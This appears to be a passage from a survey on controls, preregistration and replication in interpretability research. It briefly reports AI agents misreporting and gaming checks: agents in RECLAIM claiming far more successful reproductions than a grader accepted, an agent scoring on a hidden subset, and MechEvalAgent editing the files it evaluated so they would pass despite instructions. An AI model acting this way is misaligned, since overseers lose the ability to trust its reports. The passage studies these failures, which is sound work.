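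### Removing the right heads

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang began by auditing existing code for ablating attention heads. Each head in a layer produces a separate output, and the layer then mixes these outputs. The code zeroed part of the mixed result, so it removed a little of every head's output instead of all of one head's output.

Huang compared this method with a correct one on GPT-2 Small, using prompts that list four words and then repeat the first three, so the model should produce the fourth. The two methods' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Comparing the faulty method's top five with random heads might not have revealed the error, because the same faulty code would have ablated the random heads too. Huang instead wrote tests to confirm that the corrected code changed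 only the intended head.

With the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which makes the word about a third less likely. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 nats for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. No control set had as large an effect as the chosen heads. The same-layer comparison was important because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything the model computes later.

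These controls show that the heads matter for copying, but the same heads might matter just as much for other tasks. Huang therefore tested them on the arithmetic task. A negative control needs a score that can drop, however, and GPT-2 Small always got this task wrong. With accuracy as the measure, any five heads would have looked specific to copying.

Log probability did have room to fall. The chosen heads lowered it by 0.139 nats more for copying than for arithmetic, and about two-thirds of the effect on copying also appeared in arithmetic. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and random sets matched or exceeded it about 27% of the time. Evidence of specificity was much stronger in the smaller model DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 Small, there is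 strong evidence that these heads matter for copying but only weak evidence that they are specific to it.

Huang also notes that setting a head's output to zero creates activations that never occurred in training. Huang zeroed the random heads too, so a general reaction to zeros cannot explain the whole effect. But some of the chosen heads might matter only because later layers rely on their average output, as Wang and colleagues suspected in the IOI circuit. Mean ablation could test this, but Huang did not run it.

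### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested very many places without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some passed by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, then averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this from the activations better than chance, although the network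 had learned nothing about language.

The correlations and the probe probably succeeded for different reasons. A team that tests ten directions in each of 12 layers runs 120 tests, and about six will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would fix that. The probe is a harder problem because a random network still turns different words into different activations. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which activations go with praise, so the knowledge of sentiment comes from the probe's training, not the network.

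Methods other than probes are also affected. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers. Others have obtained circuits from random toy networks. Another result proves that, in general, existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks.

Their first remedy is to apply the same method to a trained network and to randomised copies of it, and count only results that the copies do not match. For probes, this eliminated some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. For emotion vectors, Hollowell's comparison with Gemma's token embeddings similarly showed how much of the pattern existed before the model computed anything.

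Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a better result on the trained one shows that training produced the pattern, but not that the proposed explanation is correct. They recommend also testing each explanation against a plausible rival, as Stander and colleagues tried to do with cosets and matrices. Untrained networks are little use as controls in steering experiments, because they write gibberish, which contains no blackmail for steering to increase or reduce.

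### When no concept is surely unrelated

Steering experiments therefore depend mostly on unrelated concepts as negative controls, and nobody can be certain which concepts are unrelated inside a model. Ren and colleagues chose punctuality as unrelated to risk, but some of their test questions asked whether to leave spare time or cut it close, which they admit borders on risk. In another experiment, they used a made-up trait, a preference for options with short names near the top of a list. They expected it to shift unrelated choices by less than 0.1 on a scale from −2 to 2, but it shifted them by 0.8.

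A control can also be too weak. When Ren and colleagues replaced the description of a risk-loving user with an arbitrary code, leakage fell from 9.06 to 1.59 in log odds, but the intended effect on risky choices also fell, from 15.48 to 1.64. The code leaked little because it had little effect overall, so the drop in leakage does not show that leakage depends on the meaning of the description. A more informative comparison used an invented name for the trait and stated that it applied only to risk. This kept an intended effect of 9.38, with leakage of only 1.32.

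A team should therefore confirm that a control vector is active. The bookshelf vector, for instance, should make a model's stories more likely to mention a top shelf. The control should also have the same length as the targeted vector and come from the same extraction method. If two vectors of equal length harm the model's general performance by different amounts, the team could also compare them at strengths that do equal harm.

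Testing one control concept can't show whether an effect is specific, so it is safer to choose several from different subjects before seeing any results. If one of 20 control vectors changes how often the model blackmails, its concept may be related after all. If most of them do, steering is probably too imprecise to support a claim that the effect is specific.

A control vector that overlaps with the targeted one may be unfair because it contains some of the same concept. A team can measure the cosine between them in advance and replace controls that are too similar. But if it drops controls because they changed the behaviour, the targeted vector is certain to outperform the rest. Removing the overlapping component from a control also makes it easier to beat, so the team should report results for the original control as well. Shuffled labels require no choice of concept and keep much of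 the structure of the original texts, so they are a good addition to any set of unrelated concepts.

### How many controls are enough

One way to use a set of controls is to count how many have an effect at least as large as the real one. If *k* out of *B* controls do, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1)

Huang used this formula with 1,000 control sets. The table shows the best possible result for different numbers of controls when none matches the real effect. Assuming the controls are independent, the last column gives the largest share of all similar controls that could still match the real effect, with 95% confidence.

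| Controls tested | Smallest possible p-value | Share that could still match the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Ren and colleagues used 20 random sets of directions for each of their first five models but only five for each of the other four. Five sets were enough to expose the problem in Gemma 4, where erasing random directions had nearly as much effect as erasing the real ones. But that is too few to show that an effect is unusual, because even an effect larger than those of all five random sets has a p-value of 0.17.

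*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) ran 50 controls on each of five models, each patching in activations from a randomly chosen wrong item. In every model, the patch from the right item had a larger effect than any of the 50 controls. Comparing it with every control is much more informative than comparing it with the average control, because controls can vary widely. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), 24 random directions had effects ranging from 0% to 60%, with a median of 12%, so a team that tried only one or two could have been badly misled.

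A team may learn less from its controls than their number suggests. Huang's 1,000 layer-matched sets all came from the same 31 heads, so drawing 10,000 would have added almost nothing. Fifty sentence pairs about books and shelves would have the same weakness, because their vectors would probably be very similar.

Behaviours such as blackmail are expensive to measure, so a team may have to choose between more controls and more runs of each. With 1,000 runs, it could test two control vectors 500 times each or 20 vectors 50 times each. The second design would give less precise rates, with standard errors of up to seven percentage points. It would still usually be better if control vectors differ from one another as much as those random directions did, because extra runs of the same two vectors give no information about the others. If the team steers in both directions and reports the larger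 effect, it should do the same for every control.

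## When a mechanism reproduces but the replication fails

Even with a full set of controls, a team can get a mixed result. It may find that the same attention heads perform the same functions as in the original study, but fail one of the criteria it set for itself. The team then has to ask separately whether the evidence points to the same mechanism and whether the study met the criteria for that evidence to count.

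### Four verdicts

| Evidence points to the same mechanism | Study met its criteria | Verdict | Effect on the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Successful replication | Supports it |
| Yes | No | Inconclusive, with exploratory evidence for the mechanism | Gives a reason to run a better study |
| No | Yes | Failed replication | Counts against it, if the test could have detected the mechanism |
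| No | No | Inconclusive | None |

"Failed replication" can mean that a sound study found contrary evidence or that the study itself was inadequate. In the table, it has only the first meaning.

By these rules, the Gemma 4 result in the persona study is inconclusive despite its apparent match, because random directions did almost as well. Jacopin's null result for Gemma 2 2B is evidence against a plan at the newline in that model, but it would be stronger evidence with a positive control.

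### A study that misses two gates

Suppose a published study claims that a "doubt" vector makes a model ask a question before it follows an unclear instruction. The model asks 25% of the time at baseline and 60% with steering, and the study traces the effect to four attention heads. A second team tests the claim on the same model, using its own prompts and its own texts to extract the vector. The team sets all its criteria in advance and measures each rate over 400 runs.

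| Check | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (gate) | Between 15% and 35% | 52% |
| Cosine between two vectors from separate texts (gate) | At least 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Steering compared with 50 random vectors | Higher rate than with any of them | 71%, against 58% for the best random vector |
| Ablating the four heads during steering | Removes at least half of the increase | Rate falls from 71% to 57% |
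| Ablating four random heads from the same layers | Removes little of the increase | Rate stays at 69% or above |

The vector and the heads behave as described in the original study, but the team has missed both gates and therefore calls the replication "inconclusive".

The team may still publish every number in the table and report that this vector made the model ask more questions on these prompts than any random vector did, and that the four heads accounted for most of the effect. It should label these findings exploratory and mention the missed gates wherever it mentions the effect, including in the abstract.

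The team can't say that it replicated the result or that the result failed to replicate. It also can't call the effect weaker than the original, even though the rate rose by 19 points instead of 35 and the odds by a factor of 2.3 instead of 4.5. Under the noise model used earlier for extraction, an agreement of 0.41 implies a cosine of about 0.64 with the true direction. If the original vector was accurate, a vector this noisy should raise a 52% baseline to about 74%, which is close to the 71% the team observed. Nor can the team say that the effect is specific to doubt, because it tested no vectors for unrelated concepts.

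A clear effect from a poor vector is evidence, and readers can reasonably become a little more confident in the claim. The replication still counts as failed, because the team would have used the same gates to set aside a null result. Teams that enforce gates only against null results will bias the record toward positive ones.

Suppose 1,000 teams test a false claim, 5% of them get a positive result by chance, and half the teams in each group, positive and null, fail a gate. If the gates apply to everyone, 25 positive and 475 null results count, so 5% of the counted results are positive. If teams waive the gates for positive results, 50 positive and 475 null results count, and the positive share almost doubles to 9.5%.

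A team can avoid this problem by stating in advance how each missed gate will affect the interpretation of a positive or null result, and by publishing either result. For example, it could decide that a baseline outside the range rules out only comparisons of effect size. Anyone who later pools the evidence can include the weak null results along with the weak positive ones.

### Preregistration, amendments and exploratory results

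A team preregisters a gate by recording it, with a date, before the relevant data exist. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that preregistering a threshold keeps researchers from quietly weakening a claim that misses it. The paper credits its thresholds with revealing a fault in one of its own instruments, attribution patching, which is a fast way to estimate what activation patching would find. Near the end of training, the estimates tended to run opposite to the measured effects. With a looser criterion, the researchers might have explained the mismatch away.

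An amendment is a dated change to the plan, made before the team collects the results it affects. Jiang and Zhang separate three kinds of analysis in their Mamba study. They preregistered their main interventions and predictions. They added a retrieval test and a comparison with another model family as amendments, before running either. They added several controls and a comparison of two possible mechanisms while revising the paper, and label these post hoc. When they repeated 102 measurements on a second set of texts, a symmetry they had seen around newlines did not hold, so they now describe it as specific to the first set.

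A preregistration that has been amended many times can still be credible. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of model merging, went through six versions of its preregistration, logged every change and published the outcomes of all 14 predictions. Readers can check that each version came before the data it governed. But a team that amends its plan after seeing the first of several experiments already knows something about how the rest will turn out, so it should also record which results it had seen by then.

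An exploratory analysis, which the team chooses after seeing the data, can still be the most informative part of a study. Jacopin's preregistered measure of rhyming counted as rhymes lines that merely repeated the injected word, and only an exploratory recount exposed the problem. But the recount's own conclusions need testing on new data.

### When the gate is wrong

A preregistered gate can still be a poor one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), a study from outside interpretability, describes gates that often failed for the wrong reasons. It reproduces LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how an action will change a scene, so that a planner can choose actions that lead to a goal. In the simplest test, TwoRoom, the planner moves a dot around two rooms joined by a door. The original paper reports that the planner reached about 87% of its goals.

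Singh could afford only four training runs, at about six dollars each, and so set up four gates:

- The saved code had to be complete enough to run on another computer.
- The settings and data had to match the original source code, with a reason for every difference.
- The test images had to resemble the training images, as measured inside the model.
- A written statement had to set out what each possible outcome would and would not show.

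More of the gate failures Singh investigated came from faults in the gate than from faults in the run, though Singh does not give the numbers. One check compared the dot's movements with the laws of motion but used rescaled actions instead of the original ones. Another, meant to detect collapse in the model's representations, was invalid for the amount of data it used. A third read the wrong log file. A fourth rejected a working model because the check had given it actions of the wrong size.

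The checks could also miss a serious error. As a positive control, Singh ran the original paper's trained model through the new evaluation code. The model reached 46% of its goals, and every check passed. Singh became suspicious because most of the misses were extreme overshoots, and found that the code was supplying actions at the wrong scale. With the scale corrected, the model reached 84%, close to the published figure. Singh's own model reached 94%, but with only 50 goals the difference could be due to chance.

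The positive control also revealed a fault in the published instructions. The model reached 84% of its goals with the settings in the released code, but only 14% with the settings in the paper's appendix. A team that followed the appendix would have failed to reproduce the result even with the original weights, and could have blamed the method.

Singh would have been worse off without gates. Before the image check existed, Singh tested three training runs in a simplified copy of the rooms. A person could barely tell the copy from the original, but inside the model its images were 25 times as far from the training images as the training images were from one another, so all the planning results from the copy were worthless. A probe for the dot's position gave no warning because it was tested on real images, where it scored about 0.99 throughout.

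Singh also got a misleading result from a faulty setup, despite preregistering the experiment. Singh matched 110 pairs of goals by distance and confirmed that every goal was reachable. The planner reached goals in the same room 39.1 percentage points more often than goals in the other room (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). When Singh corrected the scale of the actions, the gap fell to 12.7 points. With a better-trained model it was −6.4 points, which could easily be chance. That model reached only 18% of these goals, so a floor effect might be hiding a real difference. Still, the original 39-point gap evidently depended on the particular model and how Singh ran it.

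### Repairing a gate

A team may repair a gate if it can show that the gate is faulty without relying on the main result. Singh's fourth check, for example, was clearly faulty because it rejected a model that worked. The team should then confirm that the repaired gate accepts a known good case and rejects a known bad one. It should also apply the new version to every run, including those that passed the old one, because a fault that rejects good runs may also let bad ones through.

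In the invented study, the baseline gate worked correctly. It measured a rate of 52% and flagged it as out of range. Even if the team later thinks the range was too narrow, it should keep the verdict and use a wider range in its next study.

When a team repairs a gate, it should publish:

- the original gate and its result;
- the fault, and how the team found it;
- the date of the change, and whether anyone had already seen the main result;
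- the main result under both versions of the gate.

If the team saw the main result before repairing the analysis, the repaired analysis is exploratory until it holds on new data. It helps to have someone who has not seen the result design the repair. Singh's public code includes both the faulty 46% run and the corrected one, so readers can check what changed.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

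Two 2025 reproductions of *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repaired a baseline problem in the study and revised its account of the mechanism. The original study examined what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model can recall. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 Small usually copies "Google" instead of recalling "Apple".

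Ortu and colleagues attributed the outcome to a few attention heads. In two GPT-2 Small heads, they multiplied the last token's attention to the false answer by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. They concluded that the heads help the true answer indirectly, by lowering the score of the false one.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first checked the original paper's claim that the model completes its prompts correctly when the false statement is left out. This was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for the larger model, Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 for GPT-2 Small. If a model can't recall a fact, the prompt does not test a competition between recalling and copying.

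Dotsinski and colleagues built new datasets that met the condition and repeated the experiments. The main findings held in both models, and strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 Small raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. The original paper also claimed that the factual information is located at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone"), but neither its own results for Pythia nor the new results supported this.

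The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. The odds of a true answer rose by a factor of only 1.6, compared with about 16 in GPT-2 Small, so the baseline does not explain the difference. Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the logit lens, which Dotsinski and colleagues used to choose the heads, may have picked the wrong ones. They did not test the logit lens on a known case in Llama, so the result does not settle whether Llama has such heads.

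Changing the prompt had a large effect even without an intervention. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 Small gave the true answer about half the time. Strengthening the heads then raised the share to 94%, but that figure excludes about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, for which the model gave neither answer. The model gave the true answer on 64% of all the prompts.

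Dotsinski and colleagues also replaced the word "Redefine" with other words and concluded that the intervention's effectiveness depends largely on the word. With the heads strengthened, the share of true answers was 50% for "Validate" and 31% for "Review". Much of this gap comes from the baselines, which were 6.3% and 1.9%. The ratio of true to false answers rose more for "Review" (by a factor of 23) than for "Validate" (by a factor of 15).

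The subject of the prompts was a more serious problem. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked who made a product whose name starts with its maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could copy the true answer from the prompt. With the heads strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones in these two categories and in telecommunications, but false answers remained more common in every other category.

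### The same heads with a different job

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found the same leak. They reran the original experiments, got mostly the same results, and then split the prompts by whether the subject contained the answer. When they multiplied the chosen heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer 71% of the time if the subject contained it and 23% if it did not. Strengthening random heads from the same layers left the model copying the false answer, so the effect depended on which heads they chose.

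Campregher and colleagues mainly asked whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copying of any kind. Both explanations predict the original result, because the text to be copied in the original prompts is always false. They therefore put the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should do no harm on such prompts.

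Multiplying the heads' attention by five lowered GPT-2 Small's accuracy to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten lowered it to below 70%. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten times, mostly because it answered "the" or "also". General damage probably doesn't explain the drop in GPT-2 Small, since strengthening random heads by the same amounts had not stopped the model from copying. The result is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general.

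The two studies therefore reproduced the effect and its location but changed the description of the mechanism. A team that compared only effect sizes would have confirmed both the original numbers and the original explanation. The two studies are not fully independent, because both come from the University of Amsterdam and share a last author.

### Sorting failed reproductions

AI agents now attempt many reproductions, which makes it easier to see how reproductions fail. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025, most of them not about interpretability. For each paper, it set one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget before any agent started. A separate language model then graded each attempt from its logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own verdict unless the evidence supported it.

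The grader accepted 73 of the 400 attempts. The agents had claimed 128 successes, and one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, claimed 43 when the grader accepted only 10. Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model sort the attempts into nine categories:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method but did not check it | 63 |
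| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the released files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One of the 73 accepted attempts is listed under the wrong file or model.)

About three-quarters of the labelled failures came from problems in the attempt itself, so they aren't evidence about whether the paper was right. Only the 76 faithful experiments that missed the tolerance could be evidence against a paper. Even these are ambiguous, because nobody reproduced the results by hand to measure how much they vary with hardware and random seeds. A benchmark that recorded only success or failure would not have separated these two kinds of failure.

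The agents did best with the original code, data and weights. The highest success rate was then 41%, compared with 15% when they had to write the code themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents might do considerably better. RECLAIM also checks whether a number matches, and for an interpretability paper a match would not show that the agent had recovered the mechanism.

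### Checking the code behind the claims

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator for interpretability research. It reads a report, runs the report's code, attempts an independent replication and tests whether the findings generalise. They tried it on 30 research outputs: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten repositories written by people.

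Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. Its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when Bai and colleagues did not let it run code.

MechEvalAgent tried to replicate an AI agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. It found an overlapping circuit but got a score of 0.72, too far from the reported 0.66 to pass. The original agent had calculated its score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. The failed check exposed a fault in the report, although the circuit held up reasonably well.

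Other reports contained claims that their own data contradicted. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the IOI mechanism, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Another called a circuit important even though ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts. That report's human reviewers noted only that the justification was insufficient.

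The count of 51 extra failures is probably too high. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and recorded a failure if it found one in any run, and some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and only one of them reviewed each output. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. The team now restricts the evaluator's access to the files and monitors them for changes.

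### Agreement with a published circuit

Another way to test an AI researcher is to see whether it rediscovers published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. A second model compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent appeared to do well, but Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to distrust the comparison.

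The published explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as attending to the previous token, but an AI agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Scoring the agent against the published description would have penalized it for reporting its results accurately.

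Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. Haklay and colleagues tested a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments. It scored about as well as the agent, even though the agent had designed new prompts to test its hypotheses.

The agent may also already know the answer. When asked about the IOI circuit without any data, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the Name Mover Heads and the S-Inhibition Heads by layer and number. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a reader would not easily have noticed that it knew the circuit.

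To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't explain its performance. But the steady accuracy below 70% could mean either that the agent remembered the circuit or that it could still detect the pattern in the partly scrambled results.

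One proposed test needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group together heads that can be swapped. On this test, groupings from published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five circuits, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. In four of the five circuits, groupings that agreed more closely with the published ones also tended to score higher.

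This is a promising start, but validating the score against published groupings relies again on the labels that Haklay and colleagues had questioned. Planted circuits would be a better check, since researchers know what each part does and an agent can't have read about a newly generated circuit. The swap test also measures only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent has described their job correctly, which was the point in dispute for the heads that suppress copying.

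### Publishing and tracking partial results

Inconclusive replications and repaired gates are useful mainly if other researchers can find them. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited such work in its 2026 reproducibility challenge, with submissions due on July 31. Entrants could compare a published method with stronger baselines, remove parts of it to see which ones matter, try it on new models or tasks, or change how they measure success. The organisers use "baselines" to mean rival methods, including random and trivial ones, not the behaviour of an unmodified model.

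The organisers say they welcome negative results and aim to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. That may encourage people to take part, but a replication has to be able to count against the original claim. In the call, the organisers ask for random comparisons, which can serve as negative controls, but they do not mention positive controls.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes a permanent system to complement peer review. Researchers would post critiques, replications, negative results and partial results on a shared platform and could revise them at any time. Experts would turn the practices that worked well into guidelines. The system would also track which arguments and sources each claim depends on.

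That tracking would be especially useful when someone discovers a faulty gate or a coding error. At present, a correction may never reach the people who built on the original result. With a record of dependencies, they could see which of their claims relied on that result and which checks to repeat. The proposal is a position paper with early examples, so it does not yet show whether researchers would do the extra work of keeping such records up to date.
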